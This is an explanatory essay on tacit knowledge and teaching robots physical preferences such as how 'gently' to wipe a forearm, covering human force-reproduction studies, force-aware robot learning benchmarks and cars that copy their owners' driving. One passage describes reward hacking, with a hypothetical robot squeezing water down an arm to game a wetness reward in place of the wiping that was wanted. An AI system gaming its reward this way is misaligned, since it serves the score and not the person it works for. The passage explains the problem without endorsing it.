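# Specifying values for physical skills that humans cannot put into words

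## What people know about their own movements and cannot say

Robots that touch people or handle delicate things have to apply a suitable force, move at a suitable speed and let go in time. People do this all day but can seldom explain how. *Tacit knowledge* is the usual term for what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully state. An engineer cannot program a preference that nobody can put into words or numbers, so researchers instead have people show the robot the movement, push it when it goes wrong, wear sensors while it works, or talk to it.

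A person whose forearm is being wiped with a damp cloth by a robot may want it done "gently". The robot's controller measures force in newtons (a small apple weighs about one newton), and she does not know whether "gently" means one newton or four. She also cannot say how much the cloth should ease off where the bone lies close under the skin. Yet she would know within a second whether a carer was doing it right, and she could do it well enough on somebody else's arm.

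### Why the knowledge stays unsaid

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) contains his most quoted line, "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is a person who picks out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say which features they recognised. The idea therefore covers recognising as well as doing, and the woman with the forearm has both kinds of knowledge, because she can produce the right touch and tell when she is getting it.

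The sociologist Harry Collins pointed out that people fail to tell what they know for three different reasons. They could state *relational* knowledge, but nobody has asked, or they assume that the listener already knows it. *Somatic* knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is in the workings of a particular body and brain. *Collective* knowledge, such as the rules of a living language, belongs to a society, and Collins does not see how anyone could make it explicit.

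The woman has all of these kinds of knowledge about how a forearm should be touched. She knows about a tender scar near her elbow but has not thought to mention it, which is relational knowledge. When she wipes another person's arm, her hand lightens over the bone without her noticing, which is somatic knowledge. She also expects a different touch from a nurse than from her husband, by conventions she did not invent and could not list.

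An outsider could learn about the scar by asking, and could record the somatic part well with instruments. A force sensor under the cloth and a camera on the wrist capture what the hand did, whether or not its owner can describe it. Sometimes a patient observer is enough. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine in the 1980s, a member of the software team apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker and eventually saw that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then built a machine that did the same. Collective knowledge is harder to record. Instruments can capture how a nurse touched a patient on a Tuesday morning, but not the convention that made the touch proper, or what that convention would require in a situation nobody has recorded.

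Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, rejects the middle part of this picture. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, the butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used, which depends on the previous wrist angle. Cheng argues that because every variable depends on all the others, no set of if-then rules, however long, can capture the skill even in principle. The argument is good against rulebooks but weaker against instruments, since physicists routinely write coupled, continuous relations as differential equations, and a sensor can record a curve without any rule. Cheng's historical evidence is the failure of the expert systems of the 1980s, programs whose builders interviewed specialists and coded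 their answers as rules. That evidence concerns what people could say in interviews, and Collins never claimed that the cyclist could put the skill into words.

### A skill, a preference and a safety limit

A recording of forces shows what a hand did, but not whether the hand was skilful, whether the person it touched was content, or whether her skin was in any danger. Discussions of "gentle" robots tend not to distinguish between these questions.

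The skill here is the ability to keep a cloth in even contact with a soft, curved arm that may move. Anyone can test it by checking whether the arm comes out clean. A preference concerns how the robot exercises the skill. One person likes slow, firm strokes and her neighbour likes light, quick ones. Both arms come out equally clean, and measuring them cannot settle who is right, because each person is the only authority on what she likes. A safety limit is a maximum force set by what skin, joints and bone can bear, regardless of preference. Engineers can specify it as a number and build the controller never to exceed it. The *comfort threshold*, the force above which a particular person finds a contact unpleasant, is below that limit and normally below the force that causes pain.

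A robot can always stay within its safety limit and still be unpleasant to deal with. A robot that copies a considerate but clumsy helper will also copy the clumsiness, because the recording contains both and neither is labeled. The preference is the hardest of the three to identify because it can only be learned from the person, and people can agree on which of two robot motions is better without being able to state the criterion. Researchers have begun to measure this gap between what people can judge and what they can explain.

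### Pressing harder than one was pressed

If the woman cannot name a force, she might show it by pressing on her own arm and telling the engineer to copy that. A short experiment on fingers suggests that the copied press would be too hard.

Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, sat six pairs of people opposite each other, each person with the left index finger resting in a mould under a force sensor. A motor began each trial by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. The experimenters had told each person to return exactly the force just received, and neither knew the other's instructions. Although both people were trying to match the force they had felt, the forces rose in every pair, on average by 3.2 newtons over eight turns, or about 38 per cent per turn.

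To find out why, the team tested twelve more people one at a time. A motor pressed on the left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the participant had to reproduce that force on the same finger. People consistently pressed too hard when they used their other hand, pushing through the sensor, but came much closer when they set the motor's force with a joystick. When the force produced was plotted against the original, the line for direct pressing had an intercept 0.53 newtons higher than the line for the joystick and a slope 49 per cent steeper. If the joystick matches had been perfect, people pressing directly would have reproduced a force of 2 newtons as roughly 3.5.

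Shergill and colleagues favour the explanation that the brain predicts the feeling its own movement will produce and subtracts part of it, so that touches from outside stand out. They estimate that a self-made force feels about half as strong as the same force from elsewhere. The effect does not occur with the joystick because its sideways motion has no familiar connection with pressure on a fingertip. Inattention is an unlikely cause, since the task was to judge the force accurately.

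Later laboratories have used the same method many times. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* reports that people consistently overshoot, except when they use a slider or joystick. In *Functional Connectivity between the Cerebellum and Somatosensory Areas*, people pressed on a sensor directly above the finger, pressed on one 25 centimetres to the side, or moved a slider, and the force they produced depended on which they did. They clearly told the different target forces apart, so the overshoot is not due to insensitive fingers.

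People's errors in this task show scatter as well as bias. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* models the task in detail and adds noise from two sources, people's memory of the target force and the brain's prediction of its own touch. Self-made touches should therefore vary more from one attempt to the next, and the model's fit to old and new data supports this. Averaging many attempts when collecting examples from people removes the scatter but not the bias.

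So a woman who demonstrates "gently" with her own hand is likely to press more firmly than she would want a robot to, and asking her to try harder will not help. Letting her set the robot's force with a slider while it presses on her seems better. These findings may not apply to a wet cloth moving along a forearm, which gives much more sensory information than the small, steady forces tested on a resting fingertip.

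### What experts leave out

The woman is not a specialist in wiping arms. A professional who has taught a movement to others might be able to explain it. Surgeons are a good test because teaching procedures aloud is part of their job.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes how researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck that opens the airway. The researchers interviewed three other surgeons, drew up a reference list of 46 steps, and checked each lesson against it. The teachers left out 71 per cent of the items of clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. The result most relevant to robots is that the experts explained how to carry out the 27 actions only 13 per cent of the time.

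Three people and one operation make a small sample, and the share of steps that surgeons describe clearly varies. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues studied three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, and one of them described half of the how-to steps. Such percentages can also overstate how much surgeons describe, because the reference list came from interviews with surgeons. A movement that no surgeon can describe never gets onto the list, so it can't be counted as missing.

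Experts who leave out details of a movement may know them and fail to mention them, or may no longer be aware of them. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr studied golfers in experiments from 2001, which Beilock reprints in *When Performance Fails* (2003). After a long run of putts, novices and experienced players wrote down how they had made their last putt, in enough detail for a friend to repeat it. The experienced players gave about two fewer steps than the novices on the mechanics of the stroke, such as the hands and the swing. Beilock and Carr concluded that people make a well-practised stroke without attending to each step, and so remember little of it.

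They then handed out an oddly built putter. The experienced golfers putted less accurately with it, and their memories of individual putts became more detailed. Novices putted and reported much the same with either club. This shows that the experienced players had the vocabulary to describe a stroke. They could report on it once they had to attend to it, but by then it was no longer their usual stroke. A person who steers a robot arm with an unfamiliar controller may well also be more aware of what she is doing and do it less well.

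*An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia* (Barr, 2024), a master's thesis on thirty chess players, reports the same fading in players' memories of how they chose a move. The fading therefore seems to come more from practice than from the body.

Describing a movement can also make a person worse at it. For *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008), Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson had 80 golfers learn a new putt, then spend a few minutes either describing what they had learned or doing something unrelated. Among the more skilled players, those who described the putt then needed twice as many attempts to sink it as those who did not, according to The University Record's *Overthinking and motor skills*. Less skilled players showed no such effect. An engineer who interviews a skilled carer before recording her at work may therefore record a slightly worse performance.

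### What good questions bring out

Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, dispute that experts can say so little about their movements. They argue that Beilock and Carr asked the wrong question. A request for instructions that a friend could follow invites a list of steps, and the golfers gave one: look at the target, take the putter back, swing through the ball. An onlooker could have written most of it. The golfers were also writing from memory, after at least seventy putts.

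The alternative is to have people say their thoughts aloud while they act, without explaining them. Arsal and colleagues trained 52 golfers to do this and had them putt over one and two metres, from changing positions and sometimes for prize money. In contrast to the earlier result, the 26 more skilled players voiced more relevant thoughts, about six per putt compared with four for the 26 less skilled. The skilled players also said more when the putt was longer or the position new, which would be surprising if their skill were automatic. Thinking aloud slowed everyone down but did not make them less accurate, whereas describing did in Flegal and Anderson's experiment.

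Surgeons also leave out steps when they describe a procedure. The interviewers in the 2014 study used cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that takes an expert through a procedure and asks for the steps and decisions that a free account skips. The surgeons mentioned 20 of the 46 steps on average without prompting and 31 with it. Such interviews also seem to improve teaching. Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45 per cent over teaching based on ordinary task analysis.

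This reply rebuts the idea that skilled people have nothing to say. Much of what looked tacit in the surgeons was relational, and they could state it when asked a better question. The skilled golfers reported more thoughts about strategy, which meant reading the distance and planning the path of the ball. The two groups did not differ on the mechanics of the stroke, with about one thought per putt in each. One quoted planning thought, "more strength into my swing", gives a direction but no amount, as does "gently". Even when prompted, the surgeons left a third of the list unsaid. A good interviewer would learn from the woman about the scar, the order of the strokes and her wish to have her sleeve kept dry, but probably not the force in newtons.

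### How a robot learns instead

The robot needs a *policy*, a learned rule that turns what it senses into its next action. To wipe the forearm, the policy takes in a camera image and perhaps a force sensor reading, and outputs the robot arm's next small movement, many times a second. Engineers used to build a separate policy for each task. Many now start from a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, the main kind of general-purpose robot model, which learns from images, text and robot data to output robot actions. A user can type "wipe her forearm gently" and the VLA will produce a movement, but it can connect "gently" with a force only as far as its training data did.

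People can supply the missing information in several forms. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, often by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). A *correction* is a change a person makes to the robot's behavior during the task, by pushing the arm or taking over control. A *physiological signal* is a measurement of the body, such as energy use, brain activity or the skin's electrical conductance, that researchers read as a sign of effort, error or comfort. *Language feedback* is whatever people say to instruct, describe or correct.

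Some methods train the policy to imitate recordings. Others train it by trial and error to increase a number called the *reward*. Engineers can write the formula for the reward by hand or train a *reward model*, which learns to predict the reward from recordings of behaviour. A reward model helps when people can judge a performance but cannot give a formula for their judgement. However, its predictions can only be based on what the recordings contain, and a video of a cloth on an arm shows very little of the force.

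Suppose the engineers write the formula themselves. The robot earns a point for every square centimetre of skin the cloth wets and loses points whenever the force exceeds 10 newtons. The highest-scoring wipe is then a fast scrub at 9.9 newtons, which is not what the woman meant. The difference between the behaviour people want and the behaviour the training signal ranks best is the *specification gap*. The gap can also arise without a formula. If the signal is closeness to a demonstration, and the demonstrator pressed harder than the woman would like, the top-ranked behaviour will also be too hard.

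The gap exists before training starts. During training, it can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the robot gains a high reward through behaviour that people do not want. For example, instead of wiping, the robot might learn to squeeze the cloth above the elbow and let the water run down the arm, which wets every square centimetre with almost no force.

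## Showing a robot how hard to press: wiping, peeling and inserting

An engineer who does not trust a formula for "gently" can instead have a skilled carer steer the robot through the wipe, then train a policy to copy her. Many robots now learn to wipe, peel and insert things this way. Whether they also learn how hard to press depends on whether the recording includes force measurements, which ordinary recordings do not.

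### What the recording leaves out

In a common low-cost set-up, the operator moves a small *leader* arm by hand and a full-sized *follower* arm copies the angle of each joint. A computer records the camera images, joint angles and gripper commands many times a second. The policy then learns by *behaviour cloning*. It predicts the next joint angles from the images, and training reduces the average squared difference between its predictions and the operator's movements.

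The recording does not include the force between cloth and skin, although many robot arms can measure it. The operator does not feel this force either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *FACTR* that most leader arms are passive, meaning that their motors are idle and they receive no signal from the follower. A carer wiping by hand presses more lightly over bone because she can feel it. When she uses a leader arm, she feels only the arm itself, so she may press too hard throughout, and nobody could tell from the recording.

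A simple spring model shows how much force such a recording can hide. Robots that touch things often run under *impedance control*, in which the arm behaves as though a spring tied it to the position the operator commands. If that position lies beneath a surface, the arm cannot reach it, the spring stretches and the robot presses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, write out the full law for a robot's joints, with further terms for speed and acceleration. For slow movements it reduces to

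force = stiffness × penetration,

where the penetration is the distance from the surface down to the commanded position. Suppose the stiffness is one newton per millimetre. An operator who commands a path one millimetre below a tabletop presses with one newton, and an operator who commands a path four millimetres below it presses with four. The cloth follows the same line across the table both times, and the camera images look the same. The commanded paths differ by three millimetres in a stroke of perhaps three hundred.

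A forearm compresses under the cloth, so the stiffness in the formula becomes the combined stiffness of the controller and the flesh. The same commanded path then presses harder over bone than over muscle. If the combined stiffness is still about one newton per millimetre, a forearm that rests two millimetres higher than it did during the demonstration receives two newtons more force than the carer intended.

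Some recordings store the commanded positions, which in principle contain the force as a few millimetres of depth. But behaviour cloning penalises depth and sideways errors about equally, even though a three-millimetre error in depth can quadruple the force while the same error sideways does no harm. *FR-VLA* (2026), which describes a general-purpose robot model with force sensing, lists a related limitation. Demonstrators use changes in force to guide very small adjustments, and imitation dilutes these because they are tiny compared with the whole movement.

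### Letting the operator feel the contact

Cheap leader arms already have motors in their joints, and Liu and colleagues use these motors to let the operator feel contact. The follower measures the torque that outside contact exerts on each of its joints, and the leader's motors reproduce a scaled-down copy, minus a damping term that stops the arm from shaking. The operator feels the table or the box but not the follower's own weight and friction, which an earlier two-way design also transmitted.

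They compared this arm with a passive one in a user study of four tasks: lifting a box with two arms, pivoting an object against a corner, moving soft fruit and rolling dough. Force feedback raised the completion rate by 64.7 per cent, cut the time taken by 37.4 per cent and improved users' ratings of ease by 83.3 per cent. With the passive arm, operators often lost contact with the object. They could also easily push the leader well past the point where the follower had stopped, stretching the spring in the spring model without feeling it. When the contact then broke, the follower lurched and exceeded its speed limits, which would matter far more than the time saved if the robot were wiping a person.

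An operator who feels the contact may still press with the wrong force. The operator feels a scaled-down version of what it is like to press, but not what it is like to be wiped. People overshoot when they reproduce a force with their own finger but mostly don't when they use a joystick, and it is unclear which of these a leader arm resembles. The user study measured completion, time and ease, so its results can't show whether people overshoot with a leader arm.

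The sensors may also be too coarse. Liu and colleagues say the limited precision of their joint-torque sensors is a weakness when force must be adjusted subtly. Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025), using a different arm in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, could reliably detect changes of about 3.3 newtons from the joints while the arm moved, compared with about 0.5 newtons from touch sensors on the robot's hand. A robot relying on such joints might not detect the difference between wiping at one newton and at four.

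### Getting the policy to use force

A policy that receives a force reading may still ignore it. The reading stays near zero until the robot touches something, while the images change constantly, so the policy tends to learn to rely on the images. Liu and colleagues counter this by blurring the images heavily at the start of training and gradually sharpening them, so that the policy learns from force first. On objects absent from training, a camera-only policy succeeded in 21.3 per cent of trials. Adding the force reading raised this to 61.2 per cent, and adding the blurring too raised it to 87.5 per cent. On familiar objects the three policies did about equally well, except at rolling dough, where the camera-only policy squashed the dough without rolling it. The images look much the same throughout the back-and-forth stroke, but the torque rises and falls with the motion.

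Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to VLAs. Early in training, they compress what the model takes from images and language, then relax the compression. For π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, average success on five tasks, including wiping a whiteboard and inserting a USB plug, rose from 25.32 to 60.68 per cent. In a smaller test on three of the tasks, nearly three-quarters of the gain came from compression alone, without any force reading. The original model succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. Compression with joint positions raised this to 46.7 per cent, and replacing the positions with joint torques to add force information raised it to 56.7 per cent.

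In *ForceVLA* (2025), Yu, Liu and colleagues also start from π0. They add a six-axis reading (three forces and three torques at the robot's hand) after the model has interpreted the images and the instruction. A small routing network then sends each piece of the combined information to one of four specialised sub-networks. Five operators recorded 244 demonstrations of pumping a bottle, inserting a plug and a USB drive, wiping a whiteboard and peeling a cucumber. The new model succeeded in 60.5 per cent of trials on average, compared with 37.3 per cent for the standard π0. The data accurately record how hard the robot pressed, but the operators chose those forces without feeling them, because the virtual-reality controller they used to steer the robot gave no force feedback.

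He, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FAWAM*, used leader arms built on the FACTR design and measured how much each of three uses of force improved a robot's success. The tasks were erasing a board, peeling a cucumber, pivoting a heavy box and wiping a vase, with 20 trials of each. Their camera-only model succeeded in 48.75 per cent of trials. Adding recent force readings as an input raised this by 7.5 percentage points, and training the model to predict the coming forces along with its own movements added another 17.5. Adding a small network that compares predicted and measured force ten times a second, and adjusts the movement when they disagree, raised the success rate to 85 per cent. This network learned from 20 further episodes per task in which a person took over and corrected the contact.

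The experimenters then disturbed the tasks midway, for example by tilting the board or changing the height of the cucumber. The robot recovered in 16 of 20 trials with the correcting network and in 3 of 20 without it. Force readings seem to be of limited use to a robot that cannot predict the right force or correct a wrong one.

*FR-VLA* addresses when force should influence a robot's movement. Its model infers from the images and the instruction whether the robot is in a contact phase, and lets force influence the movement throughout that phase, even when the reading is briefly near zero. This succeeded in 90 per cent of gear assembly trials, compared with 70 per cent for a simpler rule that gave force more influence the larger it was. The drop in force when a jammed plug comes free is as informative as the rise before it. This is a good argument for relying on the contact phase during insertion,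 where force is a clue to what is happening inside the socket. But when a robot wipes somebody's arm, the amount of force itself matters to that person.

### A reward learned from touch

The policies described so far learn by imitation, but a robot can also learn by trial and error, using a reward model trained on recordings of touch. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) present the reward model in *TaRL* as the first of this kind. A sensor on each of the robot's two fingers maps how its own soft surface deforms in three dimensions. The reward model uses the sequence of maps so far to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed.

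The model's training target for a successful recording of T steps is t/T at step t, so halfway through the target is 0.5. For a failed recording, the target is zero at every step. Wu and colleagues also make artificial recordings by playing a success forward to step i and then backward for t steps, with the target (i − t)/T. If a 100-step recording runs to step 60 and rewinds by 20, the target is 0.4. The model learns from these that progress can be lost, for instance when an object slips out of the fingers. During trial-and-error training, the robot receives the task's ordinary reward plus a weighted share of the model's progress estimate.

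In simulation, the method raised success at threading a nut from 34 to 56 per cent, using a reward model trained on 200 successful and 800 failed attempts. On a real robot, 40 successes and 40 failures were enough to train a reward model that raised success at picking up a cube from 37 to 97 per cent. Success at picking up a peg rose by 45 percentage points, but success at inserting it rose by only 10. Wu and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward that the robot received whenever it was holding the object. This worked less well because, once the robot had a grip, it received the same reward for good and bad behaviour.

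The way Wu and colleagues prepare the data makes gentleness hard to reward. Before the maps reach the reward model, the software divides every value in a sequence by the largest value in that sequence, which they describe as "removing absolute force magnitudes". If the sensor's surface deforms in proportion to the force, a four-newton grip produces values four times as large as a one-newton grip with the same timing. The division cancels that factor, so both grips earn the same reward. Some trace of the force may survive, because a harder press also flattens the surface over a wider area, but the rescaling is meant to remove the quantity that "gently" refers to.

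Rescaling is useful because deformation varies greatly from one object to another, and a reward model that ignores its size can transfer between them. One trained on placing a box also sped up learning to place a can. Rescaling also keeps relative changes within a recording, so a reward model could learn from a carer's demonstrations that the touch should halve over the bone, but not whether it should fall from four newtons to two or from forty to twenty. Collecting more demonstrations would not solve this problem. Labelling the crushing grips as failures would not solve it either, since after rescaling they look almost the same as the gentle ones.

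### Why two studies of touch disagree

The test by Brouwer and colleagues comes closest to measuring gentleness. Their robot reaches into a cabinet shelf packed with 25 to 28 objects, attaches a suction cup to a red object at the back and pulls it out. Some contact is unavoidable, but excessive force counts as a failure. To set the limits, the team drove the robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until the cup cracked and the box buckled or tore. The forces came to about 26 newtons overall and 6 newtons at any one point of the touch sensors. The formal limits are these forces multiplied by 0.8 seconds, the time the robot or operator has to react.

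The operator steered with a 3D mouse and could not feel the forces, but a screen displayed them and flashed a red warning at 80 per cent of a limit. If a demonstration exceeded a limit, it ended at once and the operator had to repeat it, so all 100 demonstrations in the training set stayed within the limits. The team then trained four policies with the same network and the same data, blanking out the touch sensors, the joint-based force estimate, both or neither. Over 40 new scenes each, the three policies with force sensing had fewer excessive-force failures than the one without. The policy with both kinds of sensing succeeded 80 per cent more often than the policy with neither. The researchers also counted the moments when the force had passed a limit and the robot barely moved in response, and found 412 for the policy without force sensing and 22 for the policy with both kinds.

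Brouwer and colleagues suggest that a policy without force data learns the wrong cues from demonstrations. For example, the operator jerks the hand to the right because something is pressing on its left side. A policy that cannot detect the pressure learns to link the jerk to something in the image, such as a yellow box that happened to be in view, and later jerks to the right whenever a yellow box appears.

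In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results. They tested current policies on six of their benchmark's 36 everyday tasks. Diffusion Policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise, and π0.5, the successor to π0, use cameras alone. Reactive Diffusion Policy and FTP-1 are published extensions of these two that add touch. Each policy learned a task from 100 demonstrations, then attempted it 30 times. The table shows four tasks that allowed for touch sensors, with the number of successes out of 30 and, in brackets, the share of attempts in which the force at the robot's wrist peaked above 40 newtons.

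| Task | Diffusion Policy (cameras) | Reactive Diffusion Policy (adds touch) | π0.5 (cameras) | FTP-1 (adds touch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread a nut onto a screw | 8 (33%) | 0 (27%) | 14 (27%) | 14 (83%) |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | 0 (10%) | 0 (0%) | 17 (7%) | 3 (3%) |
| Plug in a charger | 2 (80%) | 4 (83%) | 6 (40%) | 4 (40%) |
| Open a door by its knob | 30 (10%) | 29 (63%) | 30 (7%) | 29 (43%) |

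Touch did not reliably improve success and sometimes went with much higher forces, partly because of where the sensors were. Brouwer and colleagues put touch sensors on the sides of the robot's hand, where objects jam in a crowded shelf, and the force estimate from the joints picked up contacts that those sensors missed. The sensors in ContactBench cover only the inner surface of the fingertips, so the policy received no signal when the back of a finger struck the block that held the screw. Xiang and colleagues measured force at the wrist to score the policies but did not give the policies that measurement as input, whereas FAWAM relies on it.

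The tasks also require different uses of touch. In a crowded shelf, the right response to a large force is usually to move away from it. Plugging in a charger requires feeling for holes that the plug hides from the camera, which the human demonstrators did but none of the four policies learned to do. With the Allen key, touch was misleading. The key tends to slip a little in the gripper during the task, and both touch policies often responded to the slip as if the screw were tight and stopped early. This contributed to the drop from 17 successes with π0.5 to 3 with FTP-1.

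Brouwer and colleagues changed only the inputs, so they can attribute the improvement to force sensing. The published systems in ContactBench differ in architecture or earlier training as well as in touch, so ContactBench is a fair test of what a laboratory would gain by adopting a current touch policy, but a weaker test of whether touch itself helps.

One ContactBench result does favour touch. Xiang and colleagues changed the door so that the knob had to turn through 72 or 80 degrees rather than the 60 used in training, but the door looked the same. Reactive Diffusion Policy turned the knob further and still opened the door in 80 per cent of attempts at 72 degrees and 53.3 per cent at 80 degrees. The success rates of the other three policies, including FTP-1, fell by half at 72 degrees and almost to zero at 80. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.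 Force sensing helps when the sensor covers the place where contact happens and the policy can change its movement in response to the reading. Current touch policies often fail to meet one of these conditions.

### Success is not gentleness

All four policies in ContactBench open the door almost every time, so success rates barely distinguish them, but they differ in how often they exceed 40 newtons. Diffusion Policy did so in 10 per cent of attempts and its touch version in 63 per cent, while π0.5 did so in 7 per cent and FTP-1 in 43 per cent. Low force alone doesn't show that a policy works either, since Reactive Diffusion Policy never exceeded 40 newtons with the Allen key but failed to tighten the screw in every attempt.

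Most of the improvements reported above are in task completion. Yu and colleagues count full insertions and effective wiping motions, and measure the amount of peel removed. Zhang and colleagues count a whiteboard as wiped when the robot has evenly covered at least 90 per cent of the marked area, which it could do at five newtons or at fifty. In their tests, force affects the score mainly when it ruins something, for example by breaking a roll of plasticine. He and colleagues report success rates and times, although they also recorded force 120 times a second and could have reported it.

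*ForceWAM* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of test that the others lack. A robot slides a tool along a force scale, aiming for 10 newtons, and succeeds only if it completes the path and meets a contact-force criterion of 5 to 15 newtons. Most of the advantage of force-aware models disappears in this test. In 20 trials each, π0.5 succeeded twice without any force input, ForceVLA three times and FAWAM four times, differences that chance could easily produce. Researchers who propose a new method have little incentive to get the best out of its rivals, but two of the researchers behind ForceVLA also worked on ForceWAM, so a careless test of that model at least seems unlikely.

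Xu and colleagues blame the demonstrations, because a person who presses correctly at about 10 newtons never shows what happens when the robot pushes a little further or backs off. In terms of the spring, the demonstrations give the policy one point on the line but not the slope. They therefore recorded 200 episodes of "play" for each family of tasks, in which the robot pressed, slid and let go with no goal. One part of their system learns from successful demonstrations how the images and forces should change next. Another part learns from both demonstrations and play which movement produces a given change. The system succeeded at sliding in 40 per cent of trials with demonstrations alone and in 85 per cent with play added. Giving the same play recordings to an ordinary imitation policy cut its success rate from 20 to 10 per cent, presumably because it copied the aimless movements as well.

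So a robot can learn to hold a force, given the right data and a test that checks for it. But neither this test nor the one in the cabinet includes a person's judgment of whether the force is comfortable. An engineer chose the 10-newton target, and the safety limits in the cabinet came from a cracked cup and a crushed tea box. The band from 5 to 15 newtons is also wide for a forearm. The woman's choice was between one newton and four, a range that falls entirely below the band and is less than a third as wide.

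## Cars that copy their owner's driving style

Even if a robot's recordings included every force, copying them might not please the person it touches. A person may want a lighter touch on her own arm than she uses on other people's. Imitation is based on the assumption that people want done to them what they do themselves. Cars are a good way to test this, because a person can drive a route one day and ride along it on another while a computer replays her driving.

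Car makers have a practical reason to hope the assumption holds, because a car can record its owner's following distance and braking without asking the owner to describe them.

### Riding with a copy of oneself

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested the assumption on 15 students, using a stationary simulator with a projection screen, steering wheel and pedals. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 manoeuvres, such as changing lanes when the car in front slowed down. The students later returned as passengers, and the computer drove them through four stretches of road in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

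The students did not know that one of the four styles was their own. The researchers had changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out the wobbles that had let people in a pilot study recognise their own driving. For each stretch, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, an average of measurements such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in a turn. The styles students most wanted for everyday use were significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one stretch.

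On each stretch, between 80 and 93 per cent of students gave their top rating to the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they took for their own had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. One student, riding in a car that copied their own driving, said it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably". An owner who asks for a car that "drives like me" may therefore want a style quite different from their own.

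In *Should my car drive as I do?*, Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) had drivers overtake on a simulated motorway and later return as passengers. Most preferred their own style or a similar one, but everybody disliked small safety margins combined with hard acceleration. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, Käthner and Griesche (2017) had 35 returning drivers compare their own style with four typical ones. Many liked their own style, though not in every situation, and a large majority liked some of the typical styles. If one style suits nearly everyone, there may be little need for cars to copy their owners.

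### Where the argument for copying breaks

The argument for copying assumes that the way a person drives reveals how she weighs speed against risk and comfort, and that she weighs them the same way when she is a passenger. If both are true, a car that copies her will suit her.

A small calculation shows how the argument can fail even with perfect data. Suppose that a gap of *g* seconds to the car ahead costs a person *a* × *g* in lost time and *b* / *g* in worry. The total is smallest when

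*g* = √(*b* / *a*).

A driver for whom *a* and *b* are equal keeps a gap of one second. As a passenger, she cannot brake and does not know what the computer has noticed, so the same gap might worry her four times as much. Her best gap would then be two seconds. Engineers often use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the weights that would explain a person's behaviour. It could recover her weights as a driver exactly and still give her half the gap she wants as a passenger. More recordings of her driving would not help, because they would not show how much the gap worries her when she is a passenger.

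Basu and colleagues' result is mainly evidence against the assumption that people keep the same weights as passengers, but it is not strong evidence. Fifteen students, most of them under 25, are a small and unusual group of drivers. The main statistical test pooled about 60 choices, roughly four from each person, and choices by the same person are not independent, so the p-value is probably too low. The effect was significant on only two of the four stretches. On another, people chose a more aggressive style than their own, perhaps because both of the prepared styles there were less defensive than the average participant's, so a student who rejected her own driving would usually get a more aggressive style.

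Another possible explanation is that people drive faster and brake later in a simulator than on a road because they cannot feel the car move. The recordings would then exaggerate how aggressively they drive, and the "more defensive" style might be close to how they really drive. If so, people may want the same style whether they are driving or riding.

Passengers may also prefer a cautious car because they distrust computers. Basu and colleagues point to earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control, so distrust of computers may not be needed to explain the preference. But if it contributes, the preference should weaken with experience, and a car that learned it in the first week would be too cautious a year later. There is some evidence that trust can change quickly. *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile,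 Seitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that trust rose significantly among 42 Mercedes-Benz employees during a ride in an automated car on a German motorway.

### Following distance and braking

Later studies, some with moving simulators or real cars, address some of these doubts. The clearest evidence concerns *time headway*, the number of seconds a car takes to reach the point where the car in front is now. At 100 km/h, one second is about 28 metres. According to Siebert and Wallis (2019), most people prefer a headway of one to two seconds, both when they drive and when the car assists them, and individual preferences are stable. In *From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025), 28 people drove a simulator and then set the headway they wanted from adaptive cruise control, which keeps the gap automatically. They generally chose a longer headway than they had kept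 themselves, but the difference depended on their driving style. When they had to pick from three fixed settings and none matched what they wanted, they felt less safe.

*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) used a Volkswagen cabin on a moving platform, addressing the criticism that Basu's students felt no motion. Fourteen people drove a motorway, then adjusted an automated car on a touchscreen until they were comfortable. With their settings, the automated car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed nearer the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. The larger gaps are good evidence of what people preferred, since they could set them. They couldn't adjust the lane position, and a computer holds the middle of a lane better than a person does anyway, so that difference isn't good evidence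 of a preference.

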